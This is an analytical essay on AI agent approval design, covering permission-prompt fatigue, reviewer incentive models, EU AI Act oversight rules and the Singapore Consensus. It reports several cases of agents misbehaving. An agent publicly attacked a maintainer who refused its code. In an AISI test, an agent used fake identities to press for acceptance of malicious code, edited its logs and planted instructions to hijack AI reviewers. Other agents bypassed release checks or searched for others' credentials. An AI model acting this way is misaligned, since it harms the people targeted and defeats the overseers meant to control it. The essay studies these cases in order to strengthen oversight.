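Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The rates also depend on how many sessions were flagged in each mode. Suppose both modes had the same total number of sessions and ten harmful ones each, but the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and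 400 automatic ones. The rates would then be 6.3 and 2.5 percent, even though the modes were equally safe.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, commissioned the tester study, and published these results to explain why auto mode would become the default. That doesn't make the counts wrong, and the gap between 14 and 89 percent is too large for a slightly favourable choice of commands to explain. But a company selling a product has little reason to find out how well people would do with fewer prompts, better explanations and their own code at risk. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which requires more careful reading than most of the testers did.

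### Pressure, inattention and self-approval

The testers approved 86 percent of the dangerous commands, although nobody pressed them to. No agent argued for approval, and no manager was waiting for the result. Inattention, or not understanding what a command does, can therefore produce most of the mistaken approvals without pressure. How many more pressure adds in real work is unknown, because the study left out its two most likely sources, the agent's own words and the user's wish to finish.

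Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what its automated reviewer sees, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. When the reviewer did see the agent's messages and the output of its tools, it did worse on the test of overstepping, perhaps partly because a longer record is harder to read. A person answering a permission prompt does see the agent's description, and may be easier or harder to persuade than the automated reviewer.

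The second source is present whenever people approve the actions of an agent they use for their own work, a double role that Mitchell and colleagues also criticise. But the comparison with the loan officer who granted "green" applications is limited, because he lost nothing when a borrower defaulted, while a programmer whose agent deletes her project loses the project. If she works alone, both the effort of reading the prompts and the harm from not reading them fall on her.

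An employee who approves an AI agent's actions bears much less of the damage from an accident than her company does. Suppose that reading every approval prompt takes an hour a day, that on one day in a thousand it prevents an accident, and that the accident would cost the company $500,000. An hour's reading is then worth $500 to the company. If the employee would personally suffer a hundredth of the damage, it is worth $5 to her. She has work to finish, so she'll skip the reading even if nobody hurries her. A separate approver would not gain from finishing the task, but she would know less about what the user had asked for.

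Agents can also get around a barrier without persuading anyone. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a check stopped an agent from releasing software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. In another, an agent that lacked access to a system began searching the computer for credentials belonging to other people or programs. More attentive users would not prevent this if they had already given the agent standing permission.

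### Why vigilance gets more expensive

An employer could try to overcome inattention by paying for accurate work. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Wharton business school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon modelled this approach and found that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI systems become more reliable. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) derives a more general form of this result.

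In their model, an AI system gets a task wrong with probability p. A reviewer chooses how much effort, e, to put into checking, at a cost to herself of c(e). If there is an error, she catches it with probability q(e). The finished work is therefore correct with probability

1 − p + p·q(e)

If she earns R for each correct piece of work and nothing for a wrong one, she checks up to the point where

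R·p·q′(e) = c′(e)

Her effort makes a difference only when the AI system has made an error, so p appears on the left. If errors become ten times rarer, R has to be ten times larger to get the same effort from her.

For example, suppose that effort e catches a share e of the errors and costs her e²/2 dollars, and that the employer wants her to catch half of them. These are the payments that would be needed:

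| Tasks the AI system gets wrong | Pay for each correct piece | Average pay if she checks | Average pay if she never checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.75 | $4.50 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 | $49.50 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 | $499.50 |

Checking always brings her 25 cents more per task. The rest of the money rewards her for the AI system's accuracy.

Better-designed pay schemes can slow the increase but not stop it. Yin and colleagues prove that if pay depends only on whether finished work is correct, and can't fall below zero, the cost of sustaining any given level of effort grows without limit as the error rate p falls toward zero. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, the cost grows at least in proportion to log(1/p). This function grows far more slowly than 1/p. When the error rate falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, log(1/p) triples, while 1/p rises a hundredfold.

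The result depends on what the employer can observe. An employer who kept the AI system's original answers and could verify the reviewer's corrections could pay only for errors caught. At an error rate of 1 percent, a reward of $50 per catch would give the reviewer the same incentive and cost an average of 25 cents per task. But if she caught half the errors, she would collect the reward only once in every 200 tasks, and she might not want to work for such an uncertain reward. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. With errors in 5 percent of tasks and a $10 bonus for each one corrected, the reviewer would again catch half, at the same average cost, however reliable the AI system became. This works only if she can't tell the planted errors from the rest.

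Claude Code users' reward for reading a prompt is the damage they avoid, rather than a bonus for each correct answer. This reward also shrinks as dangerous commands become rarer, so the model predicts that better agents will get less scrutiny, even from users who are reasoning sensibly.

The Wharton summary says firms might respond by delaying the use of advanced AI, relying on it entirely and accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable system that keeps people alert. The last would often be a poor choice. A system that errs in 10 percent of tasks still leaves errors in 5 percent if a reviewer catches half of them, which is more than a system that errs in 1 percent leaves with no reviewer. The less reliable system is better only if the more reliable one's rare errors do much more damage, for instance because people have trusted it with more important work.

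The Indian loan officers on volume pay showed that real people also don't stop checking as soon as it stops earning them money. But people's effort does seem to depend on how confident the AI system appears. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found in a fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Yet they also gave the predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgement, so an approver who checks little doesn't necessarily trust the system much.

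### From tired approvers back into training

Mitchell and colleagues argue that inattentive approval could make agents worse. Overseeing an agent for a long time tires people, and tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly. If the developer counts those approvals as successes and trains on them, the system will come to produce more confident summaries and plans that are easier to skim. These give the next overseer even less reason to stop and think.

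The first part has reasonable support over a few hours, since the testers refused a smaller share of prompts as they saw more of them. There is less evidence for lasting damage. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers who describe losing concentration, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether a programmer misses dangerous commands more often after a year of using an agent.

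The training experiments with human evaluators and simulated users also provide good evidence that approval can teach a system to make bad work look good. The link between those experiments and permission prompts is much less certain. Developers train models on human feedback, and they judge agents partly by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. But Mitchell and colleagues give no example of a developer who rewards an agent for getting its permission requests approved, and they describe the loop as "potential".

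The loop also requires careless approvers who still refuse some work but judge it by how it looks. If an approver says yes to everything, the training algorithm has nothing to learn from, because a misleading plan and an honest one earn the same reward.

Developers increasingly use AI models rather than people to provide feedback. Mitchell and colleagues see this as another reason not to rely on human feedback to correct bad systems. It might also weaken the feedback loop, unless those models learned their standards from tired people. A developer could look for the effect directly with one of the tests Mitchell and colleagues propose, checking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue.

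They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long task. The Claude Code figures suggest that users are adapting, but many have done so by switching the prompts off.

### Agents that pressed a maintainer

An AI agent's user usually wants the work finished, so nobody has to pressure her to approve it. The volunteers who maintain open-source software, which anyone may use and propose changes to, also decide whether to accept a stranger's code, but they have no particular reason to want it.

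In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. The project required that any new code involve a human who understood the change, so Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, closed the request. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that the agent searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, looked up personal information, and blamed his refusal on prejudice and fear of being replaced. It also presented invented details as fact. Shambaugh did not accept the code, and the agent later published an apology.

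It isn't certain that the agent did this unprompted. Activity records on The Shamblog show that the post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work, which is strong evidence that a program was running the account, but they can't show whether somebody had told it to attack. The agent's owner later came forward anonymously, denied giving any such instruction, and described supervising the agent through messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The file that set the agent's personality contained the line "Don't stand down" and described it as a programming god, but contained no instruction to attack anyone. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh put the odds at 75 percent that the agent acted on its own, 20 percent that the owner directed or approved the attack, and 5 percent that a human was posing as an AI system.

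Either way, the attack took little human effort. A person who writes such a post himself spends an afternoon on it and risks his reputation. Here a program did the research and writing, and its owner stayed anonymous. In the simple model of pressure, a proposer who makes so little effort and risks so little may press hard even when he has little to gain.

The case also shows a limit of Milgrom's advice to replace discretion with a fixed rule. Shambaugh was applying Matplotlib's rule, but the agent treated the refusal as his personal choice and attacked him for it in its post.

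Other projects have adopted similar rules, mostly because of the volume of poor submissions rather than attacks. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined the AI policies of popular open-source projects and found 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI contributions. Of these, 48.4 percent were closing the request, 20.8 percent were banning or blocking the user, and 13.8 percent were refusing autonomous agents altogether.

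The UK's AI Security Institute reported a second case, in which a model it was testing pressured a software maintainer to accept code. The incident caused no real-world harm (AISI, 2026).

Documented cases of this kind are very rare. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for screenshots and shared conversations in which AI systems seemed to deceive people or act against their wishes. They found 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, and scored each from 5 to 9 for how strong and serious the evidence was. None scored 9, and only the attack on Shambaugh scored 8. The monthly number rose from 65 to 319. However, the incidents include many kinds of misbehaviour, such as deleting files against instructions, so the rise is weak evidence about pressure on approvers.

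The search could easily have missed quieter cases because it covered only one social network and relied on people to post what had happened to them. A maintainer who received a persuasive private e-mail might not have known that an agent wrote it, and one who gave in would have had less reason to post about it. Nine months after the attack on Shambaugh, Matias (2026) posted a link on Mastodon to Shambaugh's account of it and asked whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment.

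## Which approval designs for AI the evidence supports

Most of the evidence about pressure on approvers concerns people who wanted loans, valuations or clean audit opinions. How far it applies to AI systems depends on three premises:

- The system gains something when a person approves its proposal.
- Influencing that person costs the system less than improving the proposal.
- Training, or the system's own planning, finds the cheaper option.

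### Does an AI system have a loan officer's reasons?

An AI system has no career to protect, and developers can train it without using human approval as the reward. For example, they can reward a programming system for passing a thorough set of tests, so that nobody's opinion affects its score. Such a system would seem to gain nothing when a person approves its work.

But a system may still need someone's approval to finish its task. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project to solve it. A maintainer had to approve the code, so the agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept it. The maintainer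 refused. Nobody was rewarding the agent for the approval itself, which was only a step towards solving the challenge.

The premise about effort is less certain. A capable system may find it easier to do the work well than to persuade someone to approve bad work. For a routine software fix, writing good code probably takes less effort than inventing several people to praise bad code, and such cases should become more common as systems improve.

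But improving a proposal doesn't help if the approver should refuse it whatever its quality. The malicious code would have been unacceptable however well it was written. Matplotlib required a human who understood each change, so MJ Rathbun could not have met the rule by writing a faster function. The same problem can arise when a task is very hard. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look unsolvable to the agent within the intended limits. AISI thinks this encouraged the behaviour but doesn't fully explain it, because some agents with complete instructions did the same. Approvers therefore seem most likely to face pressure over the proposals they most need to refuse.

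The training experiments with human evaluators and simulated users found that AI systems can learn to mislead approvers. AISI's agent did something similar through planning, without any instruction to deceive. But such behaviour was uncommon in AISI's test, even though AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, most of them as part of one agent's sustained effort.

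The agent may have thought the situation was fictional. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably "genuinely real", but reports that the agent apparently thought the developers were part of the test. When AISI later replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. So the three premises can all hold at once, though we have no good estimate of how often they do in ordinary use.

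### Retries, volume and personal research

AI proposers may be harder to resist than human ones because they can try again with little effort. Suppose an approver wrongly accepts 5 percent of bad proposals and judges each attempt independently. A loan officer who submits a bad proposal twice has about a 10 percent chance of getting it approved, while an AI agent that submits it 20 times has about a 64 percent chance.

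An approver who remembers the earlier refusals will do better than that, but an agent can return under another name, and blocking one account does little against agents that can share accounts. AISI's agent considered using a new identity after someone publicly questioned its code. Another agent left accounts and instructions online for agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

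Volume is a problem even if no proposal is malicious. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh describes a surge of low-quality, AI-assisted contributions that makes it harder for maintainers to keep up with reviews. A volunteer with an hour a day can spend ten minutes on each of six requests, but only one minute on each of sixty.

Agents can also tailor their persuasion to one person, since they can look up that person's history with almost no effort. MJ Rathbun and AISI's agent both did this and failed, but two failures are weak evidence of how a lonelier or more tired maintainer would respond. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

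AI proposers are at least easier to test than human ones. A developer can run the same system thousands of times with actors or simulated approvers, changing one condition at a time, which a bank can't do with a loan officer.

### The firm and the user

The firm that uses an AI system and the employee who gave it the task both have targets and deadlines, so the evidence from banks and auditors applies to them directly. Even if the system itself is entirely honest, a firm can give AI approvals to staff who have volume quotas, as Countrywide did with its loans.

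Several industry professionals in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said that people who oversee AI systems may have incentives to put business interests ahead of ethical concerns. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they fit what internal auditors and appraisers reported.

Users can also fail to supervise when they are under no pressure to produce. According to The Decoder, MJ Rathbun's operator claimed that he had not read the attack on Shambaugh before the agent published it. If that is true, he had in effect approved everything in advance.

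Firms sometimes want strong approvers. The bank Berg studied set up its own approval step because it would have borne the losses on bad mortgages. The worst failures came where somebody else bore much of the harm, such as the neighbours of a polluting factory, the buyers of a lender's mortgages or the investors in a failing company. The case for an independent approver is therefore much stronger when a firm uses AI to decide on other people's benefits or medical care than when a programmer lets an agent work on her own project.

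### What each design can fix

Eight designs have at least some support from institutions or from AI experiments. The table gives a rough judgement of what each can do about the two sources of pressure and about inattention:

| Design | Pressure from the firm or user | Pressure from the AI system | Inattention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers whom the profiting side doesn't choose or pay | Strong help | Little help | Little help |
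| Random assignment or rotation | Helps if an outsider runs the draw | Helps if the system can't identify the reviewer | Little help |
| Back-checks against outcomes | Help if the checker is independent | Some help | Help |
| A record of every attempt | Some help | Strong help against retries | Little help |
| Approvals kept out of training | No help | Some help | No help |
| Fewer gates, on whole plans | No help | Mixed | Help |
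| An automated reviewer first | Little help | Mixed | Strong help |
| Rewards for finding faults | Some help | Some help | Help |

### Who chooses the reviewer

The Gujarat reform is the best evidence for not letting the party that wants approval choose or pay its reviewers, although the reform changed several things at once. The US appraisal code, which still let lenders choose appraisers, achieved less.

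For AI, a company could assign high-stakes approvals to a department that doesn't earn from the system's output, and let that department's head decide the reviewers' pay and promotion. Where outsiders bear the harm, an outside body could supply the reviewers and pay them from a fund that all the companies pay into. Hiring a review firm directly would be weaker protection. Washington Mutual's appraisal company was also an outside firm, and it gave in to the bank, its largest client.

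A reviewer from another department costs money and may also know less about the task. For example, she may not know that the user wanted the old database deleted, so she will ask questions, which takes time, or refuse actions that were fine. This is tolerable for a few decisions a week but not for every command an agent runs.

Random assignment stops a proposer from picking a lenient reviewer, but there is little evidence for it on its own. Rotating reviewers worked in Argentina, where a successor could check the same facts, but failed in rural India, where a successor couldn't.

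Drawing reviewers at random has an extra use with AI, because a system that doesn't know who will review its work can't research her or learn that she is more gullible than her colleagues. But a random draw also makes retries more dangerous, since each new reviewer gives a bad proposal another independent chance of approval. A company that assigns reviewers at random should send a resubmitted proposal back to the person who refused it, or at least show the next reviewer the refusal and its reasons.

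### Back-checks and records

In Gujarat, engineers went back to measure the same chimneys. The equivalent for AI is to have a second person check what a sample of approved actions actually did. That person should look at the database or the customer's account rather than the agent's summary. AISI's agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone questioned it.

A purely random sample will miss most rare disasters. Suppose people approve 10,000 actions a week and 10 of them are harmful. A checker who examines a random 500 each week will find one harmful action every two weeks on average, even if she never makes a mistake. If 8 of the 10 are among the 200 riskiest actions, and she can identify those 200, she will catch far more by checking all of them and using her other 300 checks on a random sample of the rest. She still needs the random sample, because without it a proposer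 could hide harmful actions among those that look safe.

Attempts are easy to record by comparison, and at the consumer-loan bank those records revealed the tampering. An AI approver should likewise see that an agent has asked for the same thing four times in different words. The log has to be kept where the agent can't edit it, and it should link attempts made by the same operator through different accounts.

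Many repeated attempts will be innocent, since retrying after an error is a normal part of programming. An approver who treated every retry as manipulation would block much useful work. An agent can also evade a record of attempts by testing several wordings in its own reasoning and submitting only the best. The record is most useful against a proposer that learns by trial and error from the approver's answers.

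### Keeping approvals out of training

A bank can reduce pressure on its risk managers by paying loan officers a fixed salary. The closest equivalent for an AI system is to keep people's answers to its permission requests out of its training data. The system would then get no reward for misleading a hurried approver.

The developer gives up useful information by doing this. She can often learn from a refusal that the system misunderstood what someone wanted, and for some kinds of work no test of correctness can replace human judgement. She could keep the judgements of people who had time and good tools, and leave out the clicks of people who were trying to get back to other things. If she does train on approval, methods such as MONA and decoupled approval can remove some incentives to manipulate it, though not the incentive to make the present action look good.

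A developer also rewards approval indirectly if she rewards finished tasks and a task can't be finished without approval. To avoid this, she would have to give full reward to a system that asked honestly, was refused and stopped. Even that might not be enough for an agent like AISI's, which pursued the maintainer's approval as part of its plan.

### Fewer and larger decisions

The bank Berg studied saved its risk managers' time for the riskier applications, and AI users can do something similar. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and the user checks each one for 30 seconds, she spends 100 minutes checking. If only ten decisions need her review, she can spend ten minutes on each in the same time.

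*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes one way to reduce the number of actions a person must review. Software blocks some actions, then lets low-risk ones through, and a person decides on the rest. The software sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. Huang and Zhou note that the result depends on how well the software sorts, but they don't test whether the design prevents harm.

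Claude Code users reject far more plans than commands, which suggests that it is better to ask people to decide on plans than on commands, as long as the agent keeps to the plan. But Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps small enough to judge, which is a reason not to let one approval cover a month of work.

Using both kinds of approval reduces this problem. The person approves the plan, software confines the agent to the files and accounts that the plan requires, and the agent has to ask again before it does anything irreversible. Like any cut-off, these limits create an incentive to stay just under them, and an agent could split one large deletion into fifty small ones. The software therefore has to add up related actions instead of judging each one separately.

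### Can an automated reviewer take the pressure?

The evidence supports using an automated reviewer to catch what people miss through inattention when they face a stream of requests. Boredom, fear of losing a job and friendships with sales staff don't affect an automated reviewer. In the tester study, it caught most of the dangerous commands that people approved.

The evidence on pressure is much less comforting, as shown by the loan officers who fed false figures to their bank's formula. AI systems have targeted automated reviewers too. According to iTnews, AISI's agent planted hidden instructions in its work to take over any AI coding assistant that might review it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had documented behaviour that targeted automated graders rather than people, which The Record contrasts with the AISI case.

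An automated reviewer therefore becomes a new target, pressured through doctored inputs instead of phone calls. In one way this is worse, because a trick that works on one copy of a reviewing model will probably work on all of them, whereas human maintainers may not all fall for the same trick. The firm can also weaken the reviewer by changing a setting, such as its approval threshold. A risk manager in the same position could complain to the board or resign, but the program will go on approving without anyone hearing about the change.

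Companies can make an automated reviewer harder to exploit. Anthropic already hides the agent's explanations from its reviewer. A company can also limit retries, send repeated refusals to a person, and require someone outside the business side to agree before anyone loosens the reviewer's settings. The developer should avoid training the agent on the reviewer's verdicts, because that would reward the agent for finding the reviewer's blind spots.

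AISI's test also shows why somebody has to act on an automated warning. The Record reports that a smaller model, which Anthropic uses to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning, at one point refused to continue and output a message that it would not assist with plans involving social engineering, then resumed its summary. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran and discovered the attack only when its security team noticed unusual network traffic.

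### Paying a reviewer to find faults

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, explain why a sensible reviewer may accept an answer that she could have improved. She can either accept the AI system's answer or work the problem out herself. A correct result earns her γ, a wrong one costs her β, and working it out takes effort worth λ. She does best to accept the system's answer if

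P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

where P_AI is the chance that the system is right and P_H the chance that she would be right on her own.

Suppose she would be right 90 percent of the time if she did the work herself, and the system is right 80 percent of the time. If a correct result earns her $1, a wrong one costs her $1 and the effort costs her 30 cents, she should accept any answer that is at least 75 percent likely to be right. So she accepts the system's answer, though her own would have been more likely to be right. If a wrong result cost her $5, the threshold would rise to 85 percent and she would do the work. A firm can push her towards acceptance without asking for it, by setting deadlines, which raise λ, or by making sure nobody suffers for a bad approval, which lowers β.

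A bonus for correct answers she works out herself can cancel the effect if it equals λ/P_H, or about 33 cents in this example. Holstein and colleagues tested two kinds of bonus in an experiment with 180 people, who classified distorted photographs with an AI system's advice. The comparison group earned a fixed amount for each correct answer. The other groups earned half that amount, plus a bonus if they solved a photograph correctly by themselves. One group could earn the bonus on any photograph, and some people pursued it at the expense of accuracy. The other could earn a larger bonus, but only on photographs where the system's confidence was low. People in that group relied less on wrong advice, and their combined results with the system improved.

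The lesson for approvals is to pay for effort where it is likely to matter. But no one in the experiment was pressing participants to approve anything, and the photographs had known right answers. If an employer paid a reviewer to find faults in an agent's plan, a second person would need to confirm the faults, or the employer would need to plant errors, as Yin and colleagues propose. Otherwise the reviewer would be paid for objecting whether or not she was right. Even with confirmation, an approver with a quota of faults will report trivial ones, such as spelling mistakes.

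### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between the provider, who develops an AI system, and the deployer, who uses it. Its rule on human oversight applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, so it does not cover most coding agents.

As of July 2026, this rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its abilities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

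In most cases, the article requires that a person be able to override the system, but not that she approve each decision before it takes effect. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

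None of this is binding yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts. In general, systems already in use before those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. However, systems already in use that are intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

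Article 14 does not require the overseer to be independent. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer chooses the overseer and must pick someone with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it remains free to organise its own staff. A lender could therefore appoint a well-trained manager whose bonus depends on how many loans the system grants. *Trust and Transparency in AI* also criticises the lack of an independence requirement. Its other criticism, that the Act leaves overseers' qualifications open, is only partly fair because Article 26 requires competence and training.

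The Act's rules on records are stronger. Deployers must keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control those logs. The deployer decides whether the approver sees earlier attempts in them.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out another gap. The provider has the duty to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but overseers work for the deployer, where any such bias will occur. Awareness is also a modest remedy, because an overseer who understands automation bias may still have to clear 300 cases in a week.

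*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts and fitting intentions. The Act deals with power and facts fairly directly. On intentions, the paper notes that large penalties give people a strong reason to follow the rules, but the Act's fines fall on companies. Those fines may make a company want careful overseers, but they don't protect an overseer whose manager would rather take the risk.

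The Act does require independence elsewhere, for the outside "notified bodies" that must certify some high-risk systems before they go on sale. The European Commission's *Article 31* requires such a body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. The body may not do consulting work that conflicts with its judgement, and it must document how it safeguards its impartiality. The person who watches the system every day gets no comparable protection. The Commission could partly fix this without a new law. It has to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and could explain in them that "authority" and "support" include protection from the people who profit.

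### What the Singapore Consensus recommends

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which came out of a conference that May, sets non-binding priorities for safety research. It had more than 100 contributors from AI companies, governments and universities in 13 countries. A companion report on AI agents adds ten principles for managing the risks of agents, the last of which is human oversight.

Its advice on inattention agrees well with the evidence. The companion report accepts that people can't approve every action of an agent that takes hundreds, and recommends human decisions at points chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. It also discusses approval fatigue and warns of attacks that deliberately wear approvers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

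The report also recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is efficient, but it leaves the approver as exposed as the trusting superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. An agent can have a perfect record on easy tasks and behave differently on one it can't solve honestly. The companion report explicitly leaves out agents that work as designed but pursue the wrong goals. The decision to relax the rules also needs an independent approver, because the firm gains from each approval prompt it removes.

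The companion report treats independence mostly as independence from the agent. It recommends that monitoring not rely on the agent's own account of what it did, and that the agent be unable to tamper with the controls that stop it. These are good protections against the agent, but the principle on human oversight lets the organisation using the agent choose how people oversee it, and sets no rule about who hires, pays or can dismiss the approver.
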